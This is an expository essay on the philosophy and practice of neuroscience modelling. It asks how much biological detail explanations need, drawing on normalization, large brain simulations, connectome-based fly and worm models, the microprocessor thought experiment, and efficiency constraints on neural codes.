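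Heeger and Matteo Carandini at first looked for the mechanism that produces the division. In 1994 they suggested a form of inhibition, but a drug that blocks inhibition by the transmitter GABA did not abolish the effect of the horizontal bar. Researchers then found that the same formula fitted the retina, hearing, the sense of smell in insects and several other systems, which seemed to use different mechanisms. GABA appears to be important for normalization in the fruit fly's sense of smell, but to have little or no role in the main effects in the mammalian visual cortex. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were calling normalization a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that brains use for many purposes and carry out in many ways.

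If normalization has no single mechanism, a description of one mechanism can't explain why it is so common. Chirimuuta argues that it is common because it helps neurons transmit information efficiently. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to be alike, so cells that respond to them would otherwise send much of the same information. In simulations from 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalization makes the cells' responses more independent. We can also use this kind of explanation to work out what would happen under other conditions, as Woodward requires, because a different environment or task would call for a different code. Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) later proved, in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, that when noise is low, normalization is efficient only if stimuli follow a particular statistical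 pattern, so the explanation can fail if an animal's surroundings don't fit that pattern.

A mechanist could say that the formula is a sketch of a mechanism, with the sum standing for inhibition from neighbouring cells. Chirimuuta has another example that is harder to treat this way. Cells in the visual cortex respond to elongated patches of the scene, and a curve called a Gabor function describes these patches well. No term in the function stands for a part of a neuron or circuit, so under Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement it would be a mere description. But the function keeps the combined uncertainty about where a pattern is and how finely striped it is as small as possible, which could explain why the cells respond as they do. If the visual cortex had to represent only where things were, we would expect the patches to have a different shape.

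Chirimuuta compares normalization with the minimal models that Robert Batterman has described in physics. Just below a liquid's critical temperature, T_c, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour shrinks roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33, where T is the temperature. The same exponent describes how some magnets lose their magnetism, although magnets and liquids are made of very different things. Physicists can show mathematically why these differences stop mattering near the critical point. Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that this demonstration explains the shared behaviour. For them, a list of features that liquids and magnets have in common would not be enough, because it would not explain why those features matter and the rest don't.

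Neuroscience has no such demonstration for normalization, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. She argues that normalization is widespread because it is useful. Her case is weaker than Batterman's in one respect, because a code can be useful without brains having it. Her explanation works only if evolution, development or learning favours efficient codes. She does not claim that the codes have to be perfect, and she thinks it is reasonable to assume some pressure towards efficiency because neurons use a lot of energy when they fire.

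Wajnerman Paz (2017), replying on behalf of the mechanists, grants that explanations of this kind imply some pluralism. But he argues that all of them are at least partly mechanistic, and that every neurocognitive phenomenon that has an explanation also has a purely mechanistic one. The second claim could be true without threatening Chirimuuta's main point, because a complete account of inhibition in the fly would explain how its cells normalize but not why cats' cells do too.

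Woodward's test helps to separate these questions. If two circuits follow the same formula with the same constants, the mechanism doesn't affect how much a horizontal bar reduces a cell's response, but it does affect what happens when someone blocks GABA. A pharmacologist therefore needs to know the mechanism, even if someone predicting responses to pictures needs only the formula.

### Whether the right detail depends on the audience

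Woodward's test applies only after someone has chosen what to explain. The philosopher David Kinney argues that the right amount of detail also depends on what the audience cares about. For example, we could say that Jones got lung cancer because he smoked, or because he smoked a certain number of cigarettes. Kinney thinks the more detailed explanation is better for someone only if they would pay to know the number.

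Kinney imagines an insurance agent, Smith, deciding whether to sell Jones a policy before anyone knows whether he will get cancer. Suppose she expects to gain $200 from a policy sold to a light smoker and to lose $1,000 on one sold to a heavy smoker, and that half of smokers are light. If she knows only that Jones smokes, she expects to lose $400 by selling to him, so she refuses. If she could learn how much he smokes, she would sell to him only if he was a light smoker and would gain $100 on average, so she should pay up to $100 for that information. If she would lose money on light smokers as well, the information is worth nothing to her, and Kinney would say that "he is a smoker" is the better explanation for her.

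This is a sensible account of which details to give someone, but it works less well for identifying which details explain the cancer. The number of cigarettes affects the risk whether or not Smith sells policies to light smokers. Kinney accepts that people sometimes want detail just to learn about the world, and says he is only trying to explain why we sometimes prefer less of it. Even so, his approach deals with a problem that Woodward's leaves open. Most details in a brain probably matter slightly, so someone has to decide which differences are large enough to be worth including.

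In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Darren Bradley takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that adding information always improves an explanation. He divides an explanation into a base, which describes what happened, and a link, which connects it to the result. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, but anyone's cough would have done the same. "If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. Leaving Bob out of the link therefore adds information. But "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed", so Bob belongs in the base. Bradley thinks people who praise explanations for omitting details have noticed what makes a good link and wrongly applied it to the whole explanation.

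The distinction is useful and accounts for much of the appeal of both detailed and general explanations. But Bradley gives relevance no separate role, and information can be true and welcome without helping to answer the question. Learning that Bob was wearing a blue tie would also tell us more about what happened, but it wouldn't help us understand why the conductor was annoyed.

For the adding network, Bradley's approach would put "unit 1 was at 1 and unit 2 was at 2" in the base, and "if the units add up to 3 and z is 3, the output is 6" in the link. Someone who knew only the sum would understand equally well why the output was 6. The separate values would be worth including only if that person wanted to know something else, such as what would happen if one of the units failed.

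## What happens when detail is added to or removed from brain models

Researchers can use brain simulations to test which details matter. They can build the same circuit with elaborate neurons and with simple ones and compare the results. They can also include one kind of detail, such as the wiring, leave out most of the rest, and see how much the model still gets right.

### Blue Brain and Spaun

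The Blue Brain project in Switzerland aimed for as much detail as possible. In 2015 Henry Markram and his colleagues published a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a young rat. It contained about 31,000 neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses. Every neuron had a realistic branching shape and its own set of ion channels, but the simulated tissue had no task to perform.

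Spaun, a brain model that Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues published in 2012, has 2.5 million neurons of a very simple type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has no branches. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Spaun receives images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. Its eight tasks include recognizing handwritten digits, counting, remembering lists and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. When it recalls a list, it makes most of its mistakes in the middle, as people do.

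Blue Brain's reconstruction can't explain why people forget the middle of a list, because it doesn't simulate memory for lists. But Markram and his colleagues used it to show that raising the level of calcium around the cells shifts the simulated tissue from irregular activity to synchronized bursts. Spaun can't be used to study this effect because it doesn't model calcium.

Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued in 2014 that large brain models will be worth the effort only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary how much detail the models include. The link to behaviour makes it easier to tell which details matter for cognition, and adjustable detail lets a modeller add ion channels when a question about them comes up.

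Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo followed this advice in 2016 by giving a version of Spaun more realistic neurons, with several compartments and a variety of channels. It still recognized digits, remembered lists and counted well. This is not very surprising, because Eliasmith's method calculates the connections so that whatever neurons the modeller chooses will carry out the intended function. The researchers then simulated tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, which blocks sodium channels, and examined how the model's behaviour changed. They could not have done this without including the channels in the model.

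Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, compares Blue Brain with Spaun from a mechanist's point of view. He argues that a large simulation has to start from a definite phenomenon to explain, since otherwise there is nothing to test its behaviour against. He also warns of the Bonini paradox, in which a model becomes as complex as its target and therefore just as hard to understand. Like Craver and Kaplan, he wants a model to include only relevant detail, and he regards idealization as indispensable for modelling systems as complex as brains.

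The paradox is a reason not to treat a detailed simulation as an explanation, but building one can still be useful, because an experimenter can change any channel in a simulated cortex and run it again, which is impossible in a rat. Detailed simulations have kept growing, and in November 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented one of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

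### One piece of cortex with two kinds of neuron

Blue Brain and Spaun differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what any particular detail contributes. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018) made a more controlled comparison in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* by putting different neurons into the same circuit. Their 45,000-neuron model represented layer 4 of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through a relay in the thalamus. The central 10,000 neurons had ten kinds of active current at the cell body and realistic branches, divided into roughly 100 to 260 compartments per cell. The modellers surrounded these neurons with simple ones because they would have behaved oddly without neighbours.

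Arkhipov and colleagues adjusted the model's connection strengths using only two half-second trials, one with moving stripes and one with a grey screen. They then tested the model on other stripes, photographs, film clips, flashes and moving bars, and compared its activity with recordings from mice.

They also built two simplified versions made entirely of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Both had the same connections and visual input as the detailed model, and the researchers tuned them by the same procedure. In one version, a spike arriving at a synapse had its whole effect instantly, while in the other the effect took time to fade, as it does in real synapses.

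The simplified versions got a good deal right. Their average firing rates were similar to the detailed model's, both at rest and in response to stripes. Like real neurons, their cells responded more selectively to films than to stripes. In the standard circuit, excitatory cells that prefer stripes at similar angles have more and stronger connections with one another. In both the simplified and detailed models, cells lost most of their preference for particular angles when the researchers randomized the strengths of the connections, but largely kept it when the researchers randomized only which cells were connected.

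The simplified versions did worse on other measurements:

| Measurement | Mice | Detailed neurons | Simple neurons, instant synapses | Simple neurons, gradual synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of excitatory input that comes from the thalamus | 36% | 41% | 53% | 68% |
| Main rhythm of the population | around 20 Hz | about 20 Hz | largely absent | 10–20 Hz |
| Selectivity of responses to films, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | too high | too high |

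The smaller the share from the thalamus, the more the cortex amplifies what it receives. At 36%, the total is about 2.8 times the thalamic part, while at 68% it is about 1.5 times. Replacing instant synapses with more realistic gradual ones brought back a rhythm but made the amplification less like a mouse's. A realistic addition can therefore improve a model on one measurement and worsen it on another.

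The detailed model also failed to reproduce cells' preference for a direction of movement. Cells in the mouse's visual cortex often respond more to stripes moving one way than the other, with an average score of about 0.4 to 0.5 on an index of this preference. Despite their detail, the model's cells scored close to zero. Arkhipov and colleagues attribute this to the simplified input from the thalamus, which included brief responses to a change in the picture but no sustained ones.

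Arkhipov and colleagues caution that the experiment can't tell us which difference between the simple and detailed neurons spoiled the amplification, because they differed in their branches, the timing of their synapses and the currents at the cell body. Better tuning might also have restored the amplification in the simple versions. As one follow-up, they suggest giving neurons without branches the type of currents that Hodgkin and Huxley described, which would help separate the effect of the currents from that of the shape.

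A successor model, with about 230,000 neurons, extended the comparison to all layers of the mouse's primary visual cortex. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes two versions, one with a core of about 50,000 detailed neurons and one whose neurons have no branches. Yazan Billeh and colleagues, who built both, reported in 2020 that the two performed similarly on the spread of firing rates.

Some questions still require the detailed version. *Layers of the monkey visual cortex are selectively modulated during electrical stimulation*, published in July 2025, used it to calculate the voltage an electrode would pick up from the surrounding tissue after a flash of light. This voltage depends on where current enters and leaves each cell along its branches. A model neuron without branches doesn't include these locations, so a modeller can only estimate the voltage from the cells' firing.

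### How complicated a single neuron is

Another way to measure what a simple model neuron leaves out is to find how large an artificial network must be to imitate a realistic neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this with a simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulated cell random patterns of input through synapses all over its branches, then trained artificial networks to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

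A network with a single hidden unit between its input and its output predicted the firing of an integrate-and-fire neuron almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was much harder to predict. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, accounting for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in *Neuron*, gives the requirement as five to eight layers.

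Most of the difficulty came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. Current flows through it freely only when its synapse is active and the nearby membrane is already less negative than usual. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether neighbouring synapses are active, and it can last for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

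This study shows how hard it is to imitate one simulated cell when the aim is to predict its firing to the millisecond. It does not show that a neuron is a deep network, though people sometimes read it that way. A smaller network is enough when what needs explaining is less demanding. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers to predict a pyramidal neuron's output. That line of research dealt with firing rates averaged over time.

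In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a cell from the hippocampus and gave it 2,200 inputs like those it might receive while an animal runs around a circular track. A two-layer model worked well here too. It explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage, about as much as a deep network did, even though the cell had NMDA receptors.

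The remaining 4% mattered more than its size suggests. Sodium channels in the cell's branches can produce small local spikes, which show up at the cell body as brief bumps in the voltage. Both the two-layer model and the deep networks predicted these bumps badly. The bumps disproportionately affected when the whole cell fired, so a model could get the voltage right nearly all the time and still get the firing times wrong.

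Kim and colleagues also found that one of the scores Beniaguev and colleagues used is too lenient to reveal this problem. The score combines the rates of hits and false alarms, and because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds, even a low false alarm rate can mean many false spikes. For example, if a cell fires once a second and a model raises a false alarm in 1% of the silent milliseconds, the model predicts about ten false spikes for every real one.

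Imitating a neuron also does not show how much of its complexity the brain uses. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from the Hebrew University brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial units. It adds that future work will have to determine which of the neuron's capabilities the brain uses. The simulated cell received random input, and a real one might seldom receive the patterns that produce its most complicated behaviour.

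### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled the brain of an adult fruit fly as 127,400 simple, identical neurons. Real neurons are much more complicated, so such a model might be expected to fail. The researchers took the connections between neurons from a wiring diagram that others had made with electron microscopes. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from predictions of which neurotransmitter it releases.

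Every neuron in the model obeys the same equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, the input g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory synapse. The change then fades within several milliseconds. The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts.

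Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. About 160 excitatory synapses must therefore be active at once to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers were free to adjust only the 0.275-millivolt figure. They took the other numbers from earlier work, so neurons in the model differ almost entirely in their place in the wiring.

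When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire every time. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, using light to activate each type in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also caused extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Since only 14 types had any effect, guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87% of them all. Finding 10 of those 14 with only one false positive is more impressive than the overall percentage.

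The model also made two new predictions about a group of taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt. Earlier work suggested that these neurons attract flies to the salt. In the model they suppressed feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were consistent with experiment, and the figure was 84% when the 106 types were left out.

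The model's mistakes are just as useful for deciding what detail it needs. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. This may explain why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also missed Usnea, a cell type needed for normal feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act beyond a single synapse. When they disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides, but only in the Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced.

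Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the fly's motion-detecting pathways using both their wiring and the task they perform. The model has 45,669 very simple neurons of 64 types, none of which produce spikes. The wiring diagram gave them the connections but left 734 parameters unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

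Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types or parts of cells responds more to light or to dark. The researchers trained 50 models, and the typical prediction among the best ten was right for all 32. These models also identified the two well-known families of cells that respond to motion in particular directions.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information from the models. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but predicted responses to motion badly. Trained models with only a coarse wiring diagram, which showed connections between cell types rather than individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Merging the four subtypes within each family of motion-detecting cells did not make the predictions worse. Merging all 64 cell types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed)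 made them about as bad as random parameter values did.

Even the wiring and the task together didn't always determine how a cell would behave. One cell type responds to upward motion in real flies, but only some of the 50 trained models reproduced this. In others the cell preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so models with the wrong mechanism performed almost as well as those with the right one. Recording from a single cell type can rule out many of these models, and the models that got this cell right also gave the right behaviour for two of the cells that feed into it.

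Rehn, Silverstein and colleagues (2011), in *A hybrid model of the primary visual cortex*, similarly reported that in mammals, measurements of cells and connections were not enough to specify a cortical network with realistic activity, so they added hypotheses about the network's function. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, interpreted the fly's wiring instead of training a model. He predicted that six cell types help the fly see shapes, which experimenters can test.

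### Signals that the worm's wiring does not show

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, so it is a good animal in which to test whether wiring is enough to predict activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

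The measured responses tended to be stronger in pairs of neurons for which a simulation based on the wiring diagram predicted large responses. But the simulation predicted the strength of each response less accurately than guessing the average every time. Adjusting the strength of each connection, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, to fit the measurements improved the match, but it was still poor.

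Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing these molecules. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three cell types it has no direct connection to, but in the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second.

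These signals explain only part of the mismatch, because even the mutants fitted the wiring poorly. The simulation's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond may also be wrong. The worms were immobilized and carried genetic modifications that made them less active than normal. Randi and colleagues point out that molecules can drift across a worm's tiny head quickly, so such signals may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

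Wiring worked well for a fly with more than 100,000 neurons and badly for a worm with 302, but the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied behaviours, feeding and grooming the antennae, and they doubted that their model would get firing rates right. Randi and colleagues asked how strong the response would be in every pair of neurons they measured, including many pairs that may not interact in the worm's normal life. The fly model also failed for a cell that seems to depend on neuropeptides, as the worm results would lead us to expect.

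Researchers now use the worm atlas to check new models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, models a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the responses with the atlas. Without any stimulus, the forward neurons settle at higher activity than the reversal neurons, which fits other evidence that the worm's network is biased towards forward movement.

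### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

The worm results might lead neuroscientists to want more data, about neuropeptides as well as wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked what would happen if neuroscientists had all the data they could want. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor, and damage any part they liked. They chose the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours to study.

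They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain injuries. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each transistor does a small part of a general job, such as adding two binary digits, which one game may need and another may not. A careless researcher might therefore mistake a transistor that only one game needed for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

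Other standard methods were similarly misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds more to certain pictures, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for finding patterns across all the transistors did pick out two real signals, the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory, but finding them doesn't reveal how the chip processes information.

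Jonas and Kording know what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from temporary stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this account. Having an exact simulation of the chip, which is more than Blue Brain has of the cortex, was not enough to explain how the chip works. This supports Miłkowski's point that a complete copy is not yet an explanation. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have looked for one, but the data didn't suggest that it had one.

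One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, and Jonas and Kording list many differences themselves. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and typically have thousands of inputs, whereas the chip's transistors are all of one type and have three terminals. Brains can often work around damage, and they evolved rather than being engineered. Brain areas may also be more specialized than parts of a processor, which would make studying what individual cells respond to more informative.

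Processors and brains also differ in where their function comes from. The difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* is mostly in the program, which is stored in a cartridge outside the processor, so no study of the processor's transistors alone could have found it. In a brain, the synapses that store what an animal has learned are also part of the machinery that uses it, so recordings and injuries may reveal more about what the system is for.

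Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand than a brain, since it is smaller, free of noise and completely open to experiment. This is a fair answer for the parts that are on the chip, such as the registers and adders. The methods failed to identify these as such, and the missing cartridge doesn't explain that failure. But the same methods may still work in brains. Shiu and colleagues also silenced neurons one at a time, in their simulation and in live flies, and identified cells that a fly needs to start feeding.

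They had an advantage, though, because they already knew what the circuit did. They could activate the neurons that detect sugar, watch the one that lifts the proboscis, and test which cells in between were necessary. Jonas and Kording had only whole games to test with, and each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

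## Biological facts that narrow the choice of algorithm

Neuroscientists can narrow their search for the algorithm a brain uses by asking which algorithms it could run, and which it could run efficiently. Similarly, it would be easier to find the adder in a microprocessor if you knew which kinds of adder engineers tend to build. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that a few simple facts about neurons narrow the search considerably, and that most other biological details have little effect on which algorithm a brain uses.

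On their account, some details constrain which algorithms can run, while others support whatever algorithm is running. A computer's limited memory is a constraint because some programs won't fit. The impurities that manufacturers add to silicon are vital to the chip, but they only support the algorithm, since the same chip can run any program that fits.

Their constraining facts include these:

- A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.
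- Spikes and strong connections use energy.
- Long connections take up space.
- Synapses seem to change using only information available nearby. This makes it implausible that brains use exact backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks, which works backwards from errors in the output to adjust every connection.

Their examples of serving details include overlapping sets of ion channels, which help neurons cope with temperature changes, and different types of inhibitory cell, which keep activity stable. They are reluctant to predict which other details won't affect the algorithm, but "if pushed" they would name spikes, dendrites, glia and oscillations, among others. They put cortical layers and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons respond) in an intermediate group, which affects how neurons carry out an algorithm but not which one.

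Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". To test it, researchers need to know what a brain area computes and which algorithm it uses, but in vision they often don't even know the task. Most of the argument relies on research into the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex.

### Why two neurons might divide the work

Many different networks can compute the same thing. If you double a neuron's firing and halve the strength of its outgoing connections, the rest of the network receives the same signals. You can also swap the positions of two neurons, as long as each keeps its connections, or have two neurons each carry a mixture of two variables for later neurons to unmix. Whittington and Dorrell call these changes symmetries, and argue that biological facts break them by making some arrangements more efficient than others. For example, long connections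 use more resources, which favours placing neurons with similar responses close together. When modellers penalise long connections in artificial networks, the networks develop maps like those in the visual cortex.

The choice between separate and mixed variables is easiest to see with two neurons. Suppose they represent an animal's position in a square box, with x running from west to east and y from south to north. The two coordinates are independent and equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and we measure energy by each neuron's average squared firing rate.

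If one neuron codes x, it has to fire at the rate x + 1 to keep the rate from going below zero. The average of x² is 1/3 and the average of x is zero, so the average of (x + 1)² is 1/3 + 1, or 4/3. The average squared rate is the same for the neuron that codes y, so the total is 8/3.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The average square of each is still 1/3, but each can fall as low as −√2 when the animal is in a corner. Each neuron therefore has to add √2 to its rate, which brings its energy use to 1/3 + 2, or 7/3. The total is 14/3, which is 75% more than the unrotated code uses for the same information. If firing rates could be negative, neither code would have to add anything and both would use 2/3, so separate variables save energy here only because rates can't go below zero.

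The advantage disappears if the box is a disc of radius 1. The average of x² is then 1/4, and x, y and both rotated variables all have a minimum of −1. Every neuron costs 1/4 + 1 whichever way we rotate the code. In a diamond with its corners on the axes, mixing is cheaper:

| Shape of the box | One variable per neuron | Code rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| Disc | 5/2 | 5/2 |
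| Diamond | 7/3 | 4/3 |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, proved a general version of this result for networks that have to reproduce their inputs exactly. For two variables measured from their averages, with C standing for the average of xy, it is cheapest to give each neuron one variable if every mixture w₁x + w₂y satisfies

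(min(w₁x + w₂y))² + 2w₁w₂C > (w₁ min x)² + (w₂ min y)²

C is zero for all three boxes. When w₁ and w₂ both equal 1/√2, the right side is 1 for all three, and the left side is 2 for the square, 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the diamond. The most important factor is whether both variables can take extreme values at once. In more complicated simulated networks, cutting off the corners of the data made neurons mix variables much more than removing data from the middle did.

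Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain two experiments on grid cells that seemed to conflict. In one, the cells' firing patterns warped towards places where rats found rewards. Those rewards stayed in fixed places during a day, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the other, the patterns rotated but still coded only position. There the animals also foraged at times for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible. An artificial network trained on similar tasks kept position and reward separate until the modellers fixed the rewards in every room. This explains both results, but only after the fact, and a new experiment that varied the possible combinations would be a stronger test.

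Exact reproduction is a strong assumption because it lets a single rare data point change the best code. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very improbable points no longer affected the network's code. They also warn that a neuron can seem to respond to a mixture of variables because the experimenter left one out. In one simulation, each neuron tracked one of three objects. When the analysis included only the first two, a neuron that tracked the third seemed to respond to a mixture of them.

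### When cost changes the algorithm

In the two-neuron example, cost affects how the neurons represent position, but there is no task for which the network could use one algorithm or another. Whittington and Dorrell get closer to their larger claim with a puzzle called twisted XOR, which Devon Jarvis and colleagues devised. A network has to give the right answer, 1 or −1, for four inputs:

| x | y | z | Answer |
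|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |

The answer is 1 when x and y match, but a network can also ignore both and look only at the sign of z. This takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. If Δ is small, they need strong connections to turn a weak signal into an answer of 1 or −1. Alternatively, the network can use four neurons, each of which recognizes one of the inputs.

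Whittington and Dorrell give each solution a penalty equal to the sum of its squared connection strengths. The smallest possible penalty is 4/Δ for the two-neuron solution, which reads z, and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-neuron solution, which recognizes the inputs. The two penalties are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. When Δ is 0.5, the penalty is 8 for the two-neuron solution and about 5.3 for the four-neuron solution. When Δ is 1, the penalties are 4 and about 4.6.

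These are different algorithms, as we can check by giving each network an input it has not seen. Take x = 1, y = 1 and z = −0.5, with Δ = 0.5. The network that reads z outputs −1. In the other network, the neuron for (1, 1, 0.5) responds most strongly, and the output is about 0.56, which is closer to 1 than to −1. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart from behaviour, or by recording whether single neurons respond to z or to particular inputs.

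However, Jarvis and colleagues had already derived the same switching point from how quickly a network learns each solution. So if a network switches at 0.82, we can't tell whether connection cost or learning speed caused it. The calculation shows that connection cost could determine which algorithm a network uses, but not that it does so in brains.

The general layout of a network can also affect what it learns. Whittington and Dorrell report that, on sequence-memory tasks, networks with feedback learn to keep items in separate slots, as the prefrontal cortex seems to do. Networks with a separate memory store instead learn to track their place in the sequence, much as the hippocampus and nearby areas track an animal's position.

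### Networks trained on tasks as models of the brain

Whittington and Dorrell base much of their confidence on artificial networks that researchers have trained on a task and then compared with brains. The best-known ones learn to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Although their training uses no brain data, they predict the activity of neurons in the macaque's visual cortex unusually well. Their middle layers best predict V4, an intermediate visual area, and their top layers best predict the inferotemporal cortex, a later area important for recognizing objects. The units have no spikes, dendrites or chemistry, which suggests to Whittington and Dorrell that such details often help carry out the algorithm without constraining it.

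Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some of these networks meet a version of the mechanists' mapping requirement. Cao and Yamins ask that a model be able to run, meaning it can take in new images and produce the behaviour in question, and that it map onto a brain the way one animal's brain maps onto another's. Two macaques don't have matching neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, so a researcher might predict a neuron's response in one animal from a weighted sum of neurons' responses in the other. They think it is fair to treat a network's units the same way.

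Their requirement excludes some accurate models. One is the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell, because its layers do not correspond to anything inside the cell.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Cao and Yamins argue that the match to visual cortex would be a remarkable coincidence if the networks had nothing important in common with brains. Untrained networks, the wrong layers of trained networks, and even a model with perfect information about every object's category all predicted the neurons' responses less well. Cao and Yamins also propose a "contravariance principle", according to which harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can recognize a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. A brain and a network that both manage the harder task are therefore more likely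 to do it in similar ways.

This is a good reason to train models on demanding tasks, but a smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones. Some of the simulated fly networks detected motion about equally well even though a key cell type preferred opposite directions in different networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 images. After the researchers trained the networks and fitted them to the scans, all nine predicted the scans well. The designs may have converged on the brain's solution, or the comparison may be too coarse to tell them apart.

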